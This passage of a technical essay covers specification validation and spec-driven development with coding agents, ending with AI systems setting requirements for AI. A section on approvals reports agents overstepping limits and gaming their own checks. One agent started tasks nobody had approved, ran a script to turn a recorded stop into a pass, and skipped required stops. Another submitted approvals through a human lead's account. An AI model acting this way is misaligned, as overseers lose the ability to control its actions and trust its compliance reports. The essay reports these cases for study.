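Many solvers can also list the statements that clash, which helps when a specification has hundreds of them. Solvers can't determine whether the five seconds should start when the car arrives, or whether the lift should ignore presses during a ride. Breaux and Singhal cite a method that combines a language model with a solver to find conflicts between requirements written in ordinary language. The method could miss a conflict, or report a false one, if the model misread a sentence.

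### Cases that nobody specified

Requirements can be consistent and still say nothing about some situations. The Software Cost Reduction (SCR) method, which the US Navy's researchers first used in 1978 for the flight software of the A-7 aircraft, makes such gaps easier to find by putting requirements into tables. One of its standard examples is a system that injects coolant into a nuclear reactor when the water pressure drops:

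| Water pressure | Injection is off if | Injection is on if |
|---|---|---|
| High or permitted | Always | Never |
| Too low | The operator has overridden it | The operator has not overridden it |

Two checks apply to each row. *Coverage* requires at least one of the conditions to be true in every situation. *Disjointness* requires that no two of them can be true together. If c₁ to cₙ are the conditions in a row, then

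c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ must always be true, and cⱼ ∧ cₖ must always be false for any two different conditions.

If the writer forgot the "not" in the last cell, the second row would fail both checks. With an override, the table would require injection to be on and off at once. Without one, it wouldn't specify whether to inject coolant into a reactor that needs it.

Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw applied these checks to a revised A-7 specification in the 1990s, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*. Their tool reported 19 faults in 36 tables of conditions. Of these, 17 were real, and all were missing cases. Nine arose because a variable had three possible values and the tables left out the third. Another three arose because the revision added a fourth steering phase without updating every table.

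The researchers then checked the three tables, with 700 rows in all, that define how the software changes mode. The tool found 57 overlaps, where one event could send the software into either of two modes. A few of these were probably harmless because the event could never happen. The whole analysis took 245 seconds.

Two teams had already reviewed the document by hand. Heitmeyer and colleagues suggest that people notice overlapping conditions more easily than missing ones, because an overlap is visible in the table. To notice a missing case, a reviewer has to know every value a variable can take, and that information was on another page or nowhere. *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) describes a later case in which tools found 28 errors in the specification of a commercial flight guidance system. The project leader had considered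 it the team's best effort to write a correct specification by hand.

These checks need no knowledge of aircraft or reactors, which makes them easy to automate but limits the errors they can find. If the writer swapped "on" and "off" in the second row of the reactor table, the row would still pass both checks, but the system would withhold coolant when the reactor needed it.

### Testing a specification with examples

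An example of correct behaviour would expose the swap. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) defines two measures that use only examples, so a developer can apply them before any program exists. Each example pairs an input *i* with a correct output *o*.

- A postcondition is *sound* with respect to the examples if it accepts every pair (*i*, *o*).
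- Its *completeness* is the share of altered pairs (*i*, *o*′) that it rejects, where a tool makes each *o*′ by changing a correct output.

Soundness and completeness are both necessary. A postcondition that accepts everything is sound but has a completeness of zero, and one that rejects everything has a completeness of 1 but isn't sound. Many formal specifications refer to all possible values of a variable, so a computer can't simply run them on an example. Lahiri instead uses a verifier to try to prove that the postcondition holds for each example's input and output.

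One specification he tested was for a method that finds the numbers two lists have in common. GPT-4 had written it, and the researchers who compiled the dataset had reviewed it by hand and labelled it strong. It requires every number in the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats. For the lists `[3, 4, 5, 6]` and `[5, 7, 4, 10]`, the correct result is `[4, 5]`.

| Result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
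|---|---|---|
| `[4, 5]` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `[5, 4]` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `[6]` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `[4]` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[]` | Accepts | Rejects |

The original requires every number in the result to be in both lists, but it doesn't require the result to include all the numbers the lists share, so an empty result satisfies it whatever the input. The corrected version requires a number to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Lahiri's tool exposed the fault because the original also accepted `[4]` and `[5]`, and the tool gave the original a completeness of 0.6.

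A score below 1 doesn't always mean the specification is faulty. If the tool changed `[4, 5]` to `[5, 4]`, even the corrected specification would score lower for accepting a correct answer. The score also depends on which wrong outputs the tool tries. Lahiri's tool changed numbers at random and added or dropped list items, and these changes may not resemble the mistakes that programmers and models make.

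The tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the dataset. With few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. At least two other "strong" specifications were too weak. One, for a method that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference exceed the result, so a result of one million would satisfy it for a list of small numbers.

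In three cases, a specification labelled strong failed the soundness check because the example was wrong. The people who prepared the dataset had made mistakes while copying its tests, such as giving the cube of 5 as 25.

### Why validation seems to need the user

When the specification and the example disagreed about the cube of 5, the comparison alone could not show which was wrong. Anyone can calculate the cube of 5, but arithmetic can't show whether "remove duplicates" means keeping one copy of each number. A tool can compare a specification only with another statement, such as a test, a program or a second specification. If the two differ, either may be wrong, and if they agree, both may contain the same mistake. Because the user's intent is not one of these statements, comparisons can't prove that the specification matches it.

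Councilman and colleagues express this with two sets: all programs the user would accept, and all programs that satisfy the specification. A verifier can test whether a program is in the second set, but nothing can directly test whether it is in the first, because only the user knows what would be acceptable, and the user may not be able to read the program. The specification is unsound if it excludes programs from the first set, and incomplete if it admits programs outside that set. Lahiri's measures estimate both errors from a sample of examples, so any mistakes in the sample also affect the estimates.

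I think the argument is sound as far as it goes, but it rules out certainty rather than useful evidence.

A user's approval is fallible evidence of what they want, because users misread formulas, forget cases and change their minds. If validation required proof of a perfect match with intent, even users couldn't validate specifications. A check is useful if it makes serious misunderstandings unlikely, and written evidence can sometimes do that without anyone having to answer a new question.

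Users do have one advantage over written evidence, in that they can make decisions. If the bank with the cash machines has no policy for a broken line, its records can't supply one, but a manager can choose one, and that choice settles what the specification should require.

### Evidence that can replace an answer

Existing tests often record an answer somebody gave earlier. In Lahiri's dataset, the tests showed that GPT-4 had chosen the wrong reading of "remove duplicates". But tests cover only the cases their writers thought of, and they can be wrong, as the cube of 5 example shows.

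A program that already does the job is more useful, since it gives an output for any input. A tool can run it alongside the new program and report any differences in their outputs. This works well for a translation such as Bun's, where the goal is to keep the old behaviour. It doesn't help with new software, or when customers are complaining about how the old program behaves.

A language model could also predict what the user would say. It might be right about most routine questions, but if each prediction has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that 20 predictions are all right is only 36 per cent. The errors would probably be in the choices that distinguish one company from others, since models simulating survey respondents did badly on differences between groups. Measuring how often the predictions are right would also require answers from real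 users.

### Two readings of the same text

Another substitute is to compare two formal descriptions of the same requirements. In *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues (1998) checked a description of how a system operates against a list of properties it should have. Language models make a second description easy to produce, but it is useful only if it is written from the original text.

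*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this on 96 documents that set out who may take part in clinical trials. One model turned the numerical conditions, such as age limits, into a formal specification. A second model, given the specification's variable names but not its limits, read the same document and wrote a program to decide who was eligible. A verifier then checked whether the program and the specification always gave the same answer.

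| Wrote the specification | Wrote the program | Agreed | One missed a condition | Contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

The percentages exclude documents where the process failed for technical reasons. Even when the same model did both jobs, its two readings differed in about 41 per cent of documents, and the readings from the newest pair of models differed more often.

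Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, because Maji told the first model to follow the wording literally and the second to infer limits that the text only implied. The first model might skip the word "adults", for example, while the second might take it to mean 18 or over. Nobody established which readings were correct, so the results don't show how many disagreements exposed a mistake, or how often both models agreed on a wrong reading.

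The experiment shows how easily a check can lose its independence. In an earlier version, Maji gave both models the same list of conditions already extracted from the text. The programs then passed at the first attempt in 50 of 52 documents, because the models no longer had to interpret the text separately. In one case from the main experiment, GPT-4.1 nano's program called the specification it was supposed to match, so it could not fail the check.

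### When author and checker share a mistake

Suppose a model formalises 100 requirements and misreads 10 of them, and a checker also misreads 10 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, the checker will misread about one of the author's ten, so about 1 per cent of the requirements slip past both. (The figure is lower if the two sometimes misread the same requirement in different ways, since a comparison would expose the difference.) If the checker shares all the author's misreadings, the full 10 per cent slip past. In general, the share is

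0.10 × *r*

where *r* is the chance that the checker makes the same mistake on a requirement the author has misread. If *r* is 0.6, then 6 per cent slip past.

An independent checker also creates work. It would catch about nine real mistakes, but it would also misread about nine of the 90 requirements that the author got right. Someone would then have to resolve about 18 disagreements, half of them false alarms.

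*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that *r* is high when a model reviews the work of another from the same family, because the two share a design, training text and reward signals. A reviewer that sees only the code can also only compare the code with itself. The paper does not measure this, but several recent experiments are relevant.

The most direct evidence comes from *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026), which studied models that write both code and tests. When models wrote tests after faulty code, the tests often repeated its faults, and their fault-detection rate was 14 per cent, significantly lower than that of tests written independently. A checker should therefore start from the original request and see the draft specification only afterwards.

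Using a checker from another developer also seems sensible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base design. The correlation was also higher among more accurate models. By contrast, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by stronger models failed in less similar ways. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so it isn't clear whether better models are better at checking one another.

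Several versions of a program can be better than one even if they aren't fully independent. In a well-known experiment, people wrote separate programs from one specification, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents and found that a majority vote among three programs was on average more reliable than a single program. But voting can't correct a mistake in the specification, because every version would follow it.

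All these experiments concern wrong answers or faulty programs rather than misread requirements, so they don't give a value for *r*. The failure-independence study used programming problems with one correct behaviour and no ambiguity, which it considers the best case for independent failures. With an ambiguous request, models may well share the most common reading, which would make *r* higher. A model that rereads its own specification can still catch slips, such as an omitted condition, but is less likely to notice that it has misunderstood the request.

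### Asking where the programs disagree

If a person has to confirm what was meant, a machine can at least choose a question that is easy to answer and rules out many mistakes. Most users would struggle to judge a formula, but they can often judge its consequences. The SCR tools let customers run scenarios through a simulation of the specification. The tools can also derive facts that would hold in every state the system could reach, and developers can ask customers whether they intended them.

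TiCoder, a system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe and test, asks about individual cases. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and a set of possible tests from the user's request.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It scores each test by dividing the smaller of the two groups, those that pass and those that fail, by the larger. With ten candidates, an even split scores 1, a nine-to-one split scores 0.11, and a test that all ten pass scores 0.
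4. It shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether the program should behave that way. The user can answer yes, no or that the case is undefined.
5. It discards the candidates that contradict a yes or no, then picks another test.

One request was for a function that recognises two groups of lower-case letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder might prompt the user to say whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`. A user who says no eliminates every candidate function that allows a third group, without reading any code.

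Fifteen programmers tried this on three short problems, working out which of the suggested programs, if any, was correct for each. They were right 40 per cent of the time without TiCoder and 84 per cent of the time when they first answered yes or no to two tests. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder, and the difference in time taken was not significant. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the study's table lists nine academics and six people from industry.

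Answering was harder when participants had to supply the correct output themselves. Their success rate was then 64 per cent, not significantly better than without TiCoder. In one problem, they had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For `[1, 2, 4, 6]`, everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to work out the answer said 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard all the correct programs. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that participants might not have rejected 3 if TiCoder had proposed it.

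The study was small, and its design favoured TiCoder because the researchers chose tests that would eliminate at least one wrong program. Participants worked from the researchers' descriptions of the problems rather than their own needs, so the results show that a concrete case helps people apply a rule they have been given, but not that it helps them discover what they want.

To test TiCoder on more problems, the researchers used a correct program in place of the user. On one set of problems, GPT-4's first choice was right 67 per cent of the time without questions, 82 per cent after one yes-or-no answer and 84 per cent after five. The researchers call these results an upper bound because a real user would sometimes be unsure or wrong.

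TiCoder can find an ambiguity only if the candidate programs handle it differently. If every candidate for "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each number, a test of that behaviour scores 0, even if the user wanted every repeated number removed entirely. A developer could reduce this risk by instructing the model to write programs for different readings of the request. Once the user has approved a test, the developer can rerun it whenever the code changes.

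## Keeping the specification as the source of the program

Tests usually stay with the code, but much of what a developer tells a coding agent is lost when the chat closes, including the reasons behind choices. The next agent to work on the program has to guess those reasons. Spec-driven development tries to prevent this by keeping a specification in a file beside the code. The agent reads the file before it writes anything, and colleagues and later agents can read it too.

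Writing the specification first is an old idea in software engineering. It became popular again in 2025 because agents can read ordinary language and draft a specification in minutes. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specification files in about 73,000 public GitHub repositories, nearly all first saved in 2025 or later. The total overstates serious use, since a single app generator created 13,749 of the repositories. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, therefore studied 266 active and fairly popular repositories more closely. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released tools for spec-driven development.

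### From a goal to code

GitHub's Spec Kit is one of the most widely used tools. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, describes its four steps:

1. The developer states a goal, such as adding photo sharing to an app, and the agent drafts a specification of what the software should do.
2. The agent drafts a technical plan, which covers the components, the data and the choice of technology.
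3. The agent divides the plan into small tasks.
4. The agent writes the code, one task at a time.

The developer starts each step with a command and should correct the result before starting the next. Amazon's Kiro has similar stages and requires approval between them.

Under Piskala's own specification for the photo request, the app accepts JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 MB, shrinks large pictures, and lets only the uploader delete a photo. It also stores photos in Amazon's S3 service, under names that begin with the user's ID. Without these details, an agent would have to guess. But the specification doesn't state who can see a photo, which is surely the first question to ask about photo sharing. The storage rule also concerns how to build the app, which Piskala recommends leaving to the plan. "Specification" has a looser meaning here than in Jackson's framework, because the file can mix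 requirements, domain assumptions and design.

### After the code exists

Piskala distinguishes three practices by how developers treat the specification once they have a working program. Suppose the owner of the photo app wants to raise the limit from 10 MB to 20 MB:

| Practice | How the developer makes the change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-first: write the specification, then drop it | Edit the code | The old file, if anyone kept it, still gives 10 MB |
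| Spec-anchored: keep the specification in step with the code | Edit both | Somebody forgets one of them |
| Spec-as-source: regenerate the code from the specification | Edit the specification and have the agent rewrite the code | The new code differs in ways the specification doesn't cover |

Regenerating code is already routine in a few fields. Engineers at car manufacturers model control algorithms in a tool called Simulink and generate C code that nobody edits by hand. They trust the generator, whereas a language model can write different programs from the same text.

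Ten of Agarwal and colleagues' participants kept a specification up to date, six added a new specification for each change to a growing record, and three discarded specifications after use. The classification has no group that regenerated the code. OpenSpec, the most common tool in the 266 repositories, keeps an up-to-date specification of each feature and a record of past changes. Spec Kit leaves the choice to the team.

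### How much detail goes in

Most tool makers wanted the specification to cover what to build and leave how to build it to other files, but most users included both. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to check 1,000 specifications from the repositories for implementation detail, and estimated from this sample that 77.6 per cent contain it. Of Spec Kit's feature specifications, 88 per cent devote at least a section to it, although the tool's documentation tells users to leave it out.

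Users added detail for good reasons, either because they didn't trust the agent or because it couldn't know something, such as the error codes of a company's internal systems. The researchers' definition of implementation detail includes such facts, but Jackson would count some of them as domain assumptions, which belong in the argument that the software will work. This difference in definition can't explain most of the finding, because three-quarters of the specifications with implementation detail name particular classes, functions, files, data structures or library versions. If a programmer renames a class named in the specification, the specification is out of date even though nothing the user sees has changed.

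Participants usually wrote specifications for large new features and skipped them for small changes, bugs and urgent fixes. This saves effort, but a small fix can change the program's behaviour without anyone updating the specification.

### Specifications that go stale

A specification and its program can disagree for two reasons. If the specification requires a user's session to end after 30 minutes and the agent codes 60, the agent has departed from the specification. If the company later decides on 60 minutes and nobody updates the file, the specification has gone stale. Eight of the 21 participants described agents departing from specifications, and seven described specifications going stale.

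An outdated specification matters more when an agent is reading it. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a cycle in which developers change the code, put off updating the specification, and later give the stale text to an agent, which can write several hundred lines a minute from it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment on a similar problem, in which agents worked with instruction files that no longer matched the code. The agents followed the stale file in 90 per cent of their choices unless somebody had added a corrective instruction.

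It isn't clear how common decay is. In the 266 repositories, 81.5 per cent of specification files had a single recorded commit, but this figure may overstate neglect. Most were OpenSpec files, which include archived records of past changes that don't need revising, and the researchers' method lost a file's earlier history whenever somebody moved the file. Among the OpenSpec files that teams should keep current, 47 per cent had one commit and 30 per cent had three or more. A file with one commit may still be accurate if the feature hasn't changed.

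Participants mostly described checking the code against the specification when they finished a change. OpenSpec has a command for this, but later changes can make the code and specification disagree again, and Agarwal and colleagues did not establish whether any of the tools would detect that. Some participants built their own checks, such as scheduled reviews by an agent, but these were costly and unreliable. One tool maker's checking command worked about half the time.

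Even with a reliable check, a person would still have to decide whether 30 or 60 minutes is right. If an agent rewrote the specification from the code, the two would match, but any mistake in the code would become part of the specification.

### Approving what an agent wrote

Nearly all the participants gave agents a goal, had them draft the specification, and reviewed the result. A person's contribution therefore depends on how much they put into the goal and how carefully they read the draft.

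People can give an agent a very brief goal and have it write the specification. Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied 18 pairs of students who had a week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. Each part of the code needed a specification first, but the students did not have to write it themselves. Agents committed 69 per cent of the 277 specifications, and the students declared only three as handwritten. Pinto and colleagues found 27 prompts that asked an agent for specifications. The prompts had a median length of 120 words, and one was "you can write the spec". The specifications agents committed had a median length of 677 words, and a single prompt could ask for several, so agents probably supplied most of the content.

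The agents' drafts looked thorough. Ninety-one per cent of them listed acceptance criteria (the conditions for counting the result as correct), compared with 73 per cent of the specifications whose origin the students hadn't declared. But only a third of the 33 students surveyed felt the specification was truly theirs, and about half agreed that it described the system they wanted.

The students also treated some specifications as paperwork. They added 14 per cent of the specifications in the same commit as the code, and one team had an agent create specifications with false dates. Only 39 per cent of the lines of code came from commits that pointed to an existing specification. That figure overstates traceability, because one project counted as fully traced although 99.5 per cent of its code was filler that the application never used. A one-week assignment with a size target is a poor guide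 to professional work, but it shows how easily agents can produce the documents a process requires.

Approval counts as validation only if the approver reads the draft, knows what the stakeholders need, and is willing to reject it. Seven of Agarwal and colleagues' participants read specifications in full, seven read them partially or skimmed them, and five left the review mainly to agents. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. In the repositories, 98.3 per cent of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5 per cent of the comments on particular lines. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, so these figures can't show how closely anyone read them.

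Reading a draft showed some participants that the agent had misunderstood them, or that they hadn't yet decided something. Much of the benefit of specifications may come from thinking the goal through in this way, and a person who approves a draft without reading it would miss that. Eighteen of the 21 participants said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team that compared specifications with direct prompting reported on Reddit that specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) and took about twice as long. The team couldn't prove that the code was better.

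Partial reading can still be reasonable if the person reads the right part. Of the eleven participants who set or checked the acceptance criteria or tests themselves, two described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The sample is small and the two groups may differ in other ways, but the difference fits the earlier evidence that people judge concrete cases more easily than long documents.

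Abdo and Brom tested a stricter process on their own work, which included scientific software and books. A person had to approve each stage in words, and a separate agent checked each document against a fixed list of defects. In its first reviews, the agent reported at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification. It often reported technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. Nobody established how many of the findings were correct, but if most were, a person who routinely approves first drafts is approving faulty specifications.

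The agent in charge once mistook a vague reply for approval. It had asked the authors whether to keep the figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones, and they replied about redoing "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent then added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, but the agent in charge edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking. The authors later had it restore the original figures.

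The same agent also checked for file changes that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four of those cases, although the rules required a stop every time. Six of the 11 came from a program that synchronised files with cloud storage, not from an agent. But the agent was judging its own compliance, and in one case it recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script failed only because it edited the wrong line. Abdo and Brom suggest that software outside the model should enforce the stops and require approval for new tasks, though they haven't tested this.

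Even a recorded approval may not have come from a person. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology start-up in which 71 of 263 code changes had no approval other than one an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

These findings show that approval is often weak evidence of validation, but they don't show how often people approve out of habit, since a good draft also deserves quick approval. None of these studies tested this directly by planting errors in specifications and counting how many the approvers caught.

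### Do requirements matter more as code gets cheaper?

Careless approval may do more harm as agents improve. In *The Specification Paradox*, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue that the better AI systems become at generating software, the more the result depends on good specifications written by people. An experienced programmer may question a contradictory requirement, while an agent may build a plausible version of the wrong thing, with tests and documentation that repeat the mistake. Sirqueira and Faciroli call it "specification overfitting" when a program satisfies the text but not the need behind it. They call a build-up of incomplete or inconsistent specifications "specification debt" because the same flaws return each time an agent generates code from them.

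The argument is right about where the remaining faults will be. Suppose a program has 40 faults, 10 from the specification and 30 from the coding. If a better agent removes 29 of the coding faults, the specification's share of the faults rises from 25 to 91 per cent. The program is much better, even though the specification still has the same 10 faults.

The claim that people must write the specifications has less support. Sirqueira and Faciroli argue that context matters, citing a study of regulatory text in which GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41 to 81 per cent when it saw a whole paragraph instead of single sentences. The extra context was already in the document, so nobody had to write anything new. Better agents may need correct requirements as much as ever but need less help finding those already recorded.

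### Rebuilding the program from its specification

If an agent can rewrite the code on demand, a team could in principle keep only the specification. Monperrus (2026) reports in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* that Claude Code wrote a small coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that the new agent then correctly implemented the same specification from scratch. Monperrus concludes that the specification is the stable record and that improving an agent means improving its specification.

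*A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the programming blog Haskell for all, states the usual objection in its title and disputes the belief that specifications are simpler than code. Writing a text that determines everything a program does is programming in a language that no compiler can check, because somebody must write down every choice, look for mistakes and update the text as needs change.

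One small experiment supports the objection. In *Disposable Implementations* (2026), a researcher deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of its purpose, design decisions and public interface. All three versions passed the 37 checks. The records and checks came to 805 lines, 3.4 times the length of the module. A well-run project would need many of the 453 lines of checks anyway, but the records alone, at 352 lines, were longer than the module.

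Monperrus's specification could probably be so short because the model's training already covered what coding agents do, and because any working agent was acceptable. The forecasting module, by contrast, had to fit into an existing library. A specification therefore has to contain more when more has to stay the same.

In the earlier invoicing example, suppose the specification requires 20 per cent tax but doesn't mention rounding. The current program rounds each line, and the regenerated one rounds the total. Both meet the specification, but the second breaks the ledgers of customers who relied on the first. The company could add a sentence about rounding, which an accountant could check more easily than code. It would have to do the same for every other detail that customers rely on, including those nobody has noticed. The objection is therefore strong for established software with many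 users, and weak for a new tool where any acceptable version will do.

Regenerating a program can also lose unstated design decisions that its existing data depend on, a problem *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) calls "regeneration amnesia". A new version of the photo app might need the database to be arranged differently and be unable to find the old photos. Besides writing the new app, the agent would have to read the existing database and write a program to convert it. The paper's experiment avoided this problem by using two small programs that held no data, and generated ten versions of each from specifications that did not change.

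## Who sets the requirements when AI systems build AI systems

Monperrus concluded that improving a coding agent means improving its specification. If that is right, how fast AI systems can improve one another may depend on who writes the specifications. In a *self-improvement loop*, AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. When people do none of the work, AI companies call the loop recursive self-improvement.

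There is a simple argument that requirements work would limit how fast AI systems can build AI systems. AI systems are software, building software needs requirements, and requirements come from people. So however quickly agents write code, each new system has to wait while people work out what it should do.

### How often the goals have to change

AI systems are only partly software. A language model consists mostly of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody specifies what each number should be. But ordinary software prepares the training data, runs the training and tests the result, so treating AI systems as software still fits much of what agents do.

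Building that software does need requirements, though they can be very short. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The requirement was that the jobs shouldn't crash, which engineers knew without interviewing stakeholders. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

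The argument also depends on the unstated premise that people have to supply new requirements for every round of improvement. Suppose people need 30 days to agree on what the next system should do, agents then need 300 days to build it, and each new system halves the build time for the next.

| Round | Agents' work | Whole round, if people reset the goals each time | Whole round, if people set the goals only once |
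|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 days | 330 days | 330 days |
| 2 | 150 days | 180 days | 150 days |
| 3 | 75 days | 105 days | 75 days |
| 4 | 38 days | 68 days | 38 days |
| 5 | 19 days | 49 days | 19 days |

If the same goals serve for every round, people delay only the first. If people reset the goals every time, no round can take less than 30 days, which is the speed-up limit again. Those 30 days are only 9 per cent of the first round but about 60 per cent of the fifth, so the argument could be right in the long run and still have almost no visible effect at the start.

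The halving of the agents' time with each new system is also an assumption. If each system does research twice as fast as the last, but the next improvement takes twice as much research, the agents' part stays at 300 days. The loop then never speeds up, and the time people spend on requirements hardly matters.

### Goals that are already numbers

A goal can last for many rounds if it is a number that everyone wants to move in the same direction. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster.

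For comparison, Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. It warns that the figure of 52 doesn't represent a speed-up in real training, because it depends on how much the starting code could be improved. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

Someone at Anthropic had to write the instructions and the correctness checks, so the requirements came from people. But the company used the same ones throughout, and the gain from 3 to 52 needed no further requirements work. Much of AI development has goals of this kind, such as a lower cost of running a model, less idle time on a cluster of chips, or a higher benchmark score.

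People can sometimes turn an open question into a number as well. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the score the weak supervisor would get on its own, and the ceiling was the score of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents' goal was to close as much of the gap as possible:

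share recovered = (score reached − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, a score of 70 recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97 per cent. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, probably about ten times as many as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

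However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. In the terms used for the Warsaw accident, the agents nearly satisfied the specification, but the requirement was presumably a method that works on the models people use. The experiment had reduced that requirement to a formula for a smaller setting. Somebody now has to decide whether to change the formula, the setting or the method, and this is requirements work that the number had only postponed. (A number can also go up in ways that nobody intended.)

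Anthropic argues more generally that human judgement may hold progress back less than people expect, because major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, the faults found in each round determine the requirements for the next. That seems right for crashes and slow code, which everybody recognises as faults, but it works less well when people disagree about what a fault is. Some developers in Tang and colleagues' sessions objected to requests for confirmation, and others to wrong guesses. If a company trains its next model to ask fewer questions, it will fix the problem for the first group but make wrong guesses more common for the second.

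### Programs that request other programs

Requirements can also come from software, as they do when programs need something from an operating system's kernel. The essay *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* predicts that this will become normal. If most of the economy consists of AI agents that deal only with other agents, the users of most new programs will be other programs.

The essay accepts that finding out what users want has always taken most of the time in software engineering, but attributes this to the users being human. People did not evolve to be easy for others to understand, and they sometimes benefit from being opaque. They also don't publish their goals in machine-readable form. A program, by contrast, must have an exact meaning for a computer to run it. If a program with a carefully written specification needs another program to help with its work, it can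 copy the relevant parts of that specification into the new program's requirements.

The essay illustrates this with a function, `power(x, n)`, that raises *x* to the power *n* by three rules:

- If *n* is 0, the result is 1.
- If *n* is even, calculate *x* to the power *n*/2 and multiply the result by itself.
- If *n* is odd, calculate *x* to the power *n* − 1 and multiply the result by *x*.

To calculate *x*¹³, the function has to call itself for the powers 12, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and check each time which rule applies. Suppose an agent notices that half its uses of the function have *n* equal to 13. It can then apply *partial evaluation*, a mechanical process that carries out in advance every step that depends only on what is already known. The rules depend only on *n*, so the checks disappear and leave five multiplications:

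*x*² = *x* · *x*, *x*³ = *x* · *x*², *x*⁶ = *x*³ · *x*³, *x*¹² = *x*⁶ · *x*⁶, *x*¹³ = *x* · *x*¹²

The agent now has a second, faster program. It also has that program's specification, because replacing *n* with 13 turns "return *x* to the power *n*" into "return *x* to the power 13". The agent can keep the general function for other powers, though the new one takes some storage and took time to make. According to the essay, future agents will start most software projects this way, by combining part of their own specification with something they have noticed about their surroundings.

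The example is convincing for what it covers, but the new function only does faster what the old one could already do. An agent that runs a company's invoicing might notice that most of the company's customers are in one country. It could request a faster program for that country and copy the tax rate, invoice format and rounding rule from its own specification. If the country then introduced a new tax, the agent would have no rule to copy. It could read the law, but someone would have to settle whatever the law left open.

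Copying also spreads mistakes. If the agent's specification contains a false domain assumption, such as that an aircraft on the runway always has weight on both main landing gear legs, every program derived from it will contain the same error.

When the users of a program are other programs, a tool can check a new version against their code before release to see whether they would still work in every possible situation. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* offers this as a partial answer to the problem of users relying on features that nobody promised. In the case of the missing cent, the ledgers that import the invoices are programs, so the company could find out before the change whether rounding the total would break them. It couldn't run such a check on customers who want the total rounded.

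The essay assumes that the programs making the requests have requirements documents as good as those the new programs need, but few existing programs do. One reader with experience of very large corporate projects commented that their databases held thousands of requirements and never became fully consistent, whichever development method the company used. The essay also notes that systems built by deep learning, including all current language models, have so little visible structure that it is hard to work out what they "want". It gives this as a reason to prefer AI systems that developers can prove correct. AI companies do not currently use such systems to build new AI, so the argument applies better to a possible future than to current practice.

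Even in that future, people would have to write a specification for the AI economy as a whole, so that its members develop in ways compatible with human goals. The essay concedes that this task "remains at least as hard as usual". Programs that deal directly with people would also still need ordinary requirements work, though the essay claims these would be a small minority. Total human effort might then fall greatly, but a mistake in the specification for the whole economy would affect everything in it.

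### Who set the goals in 2026

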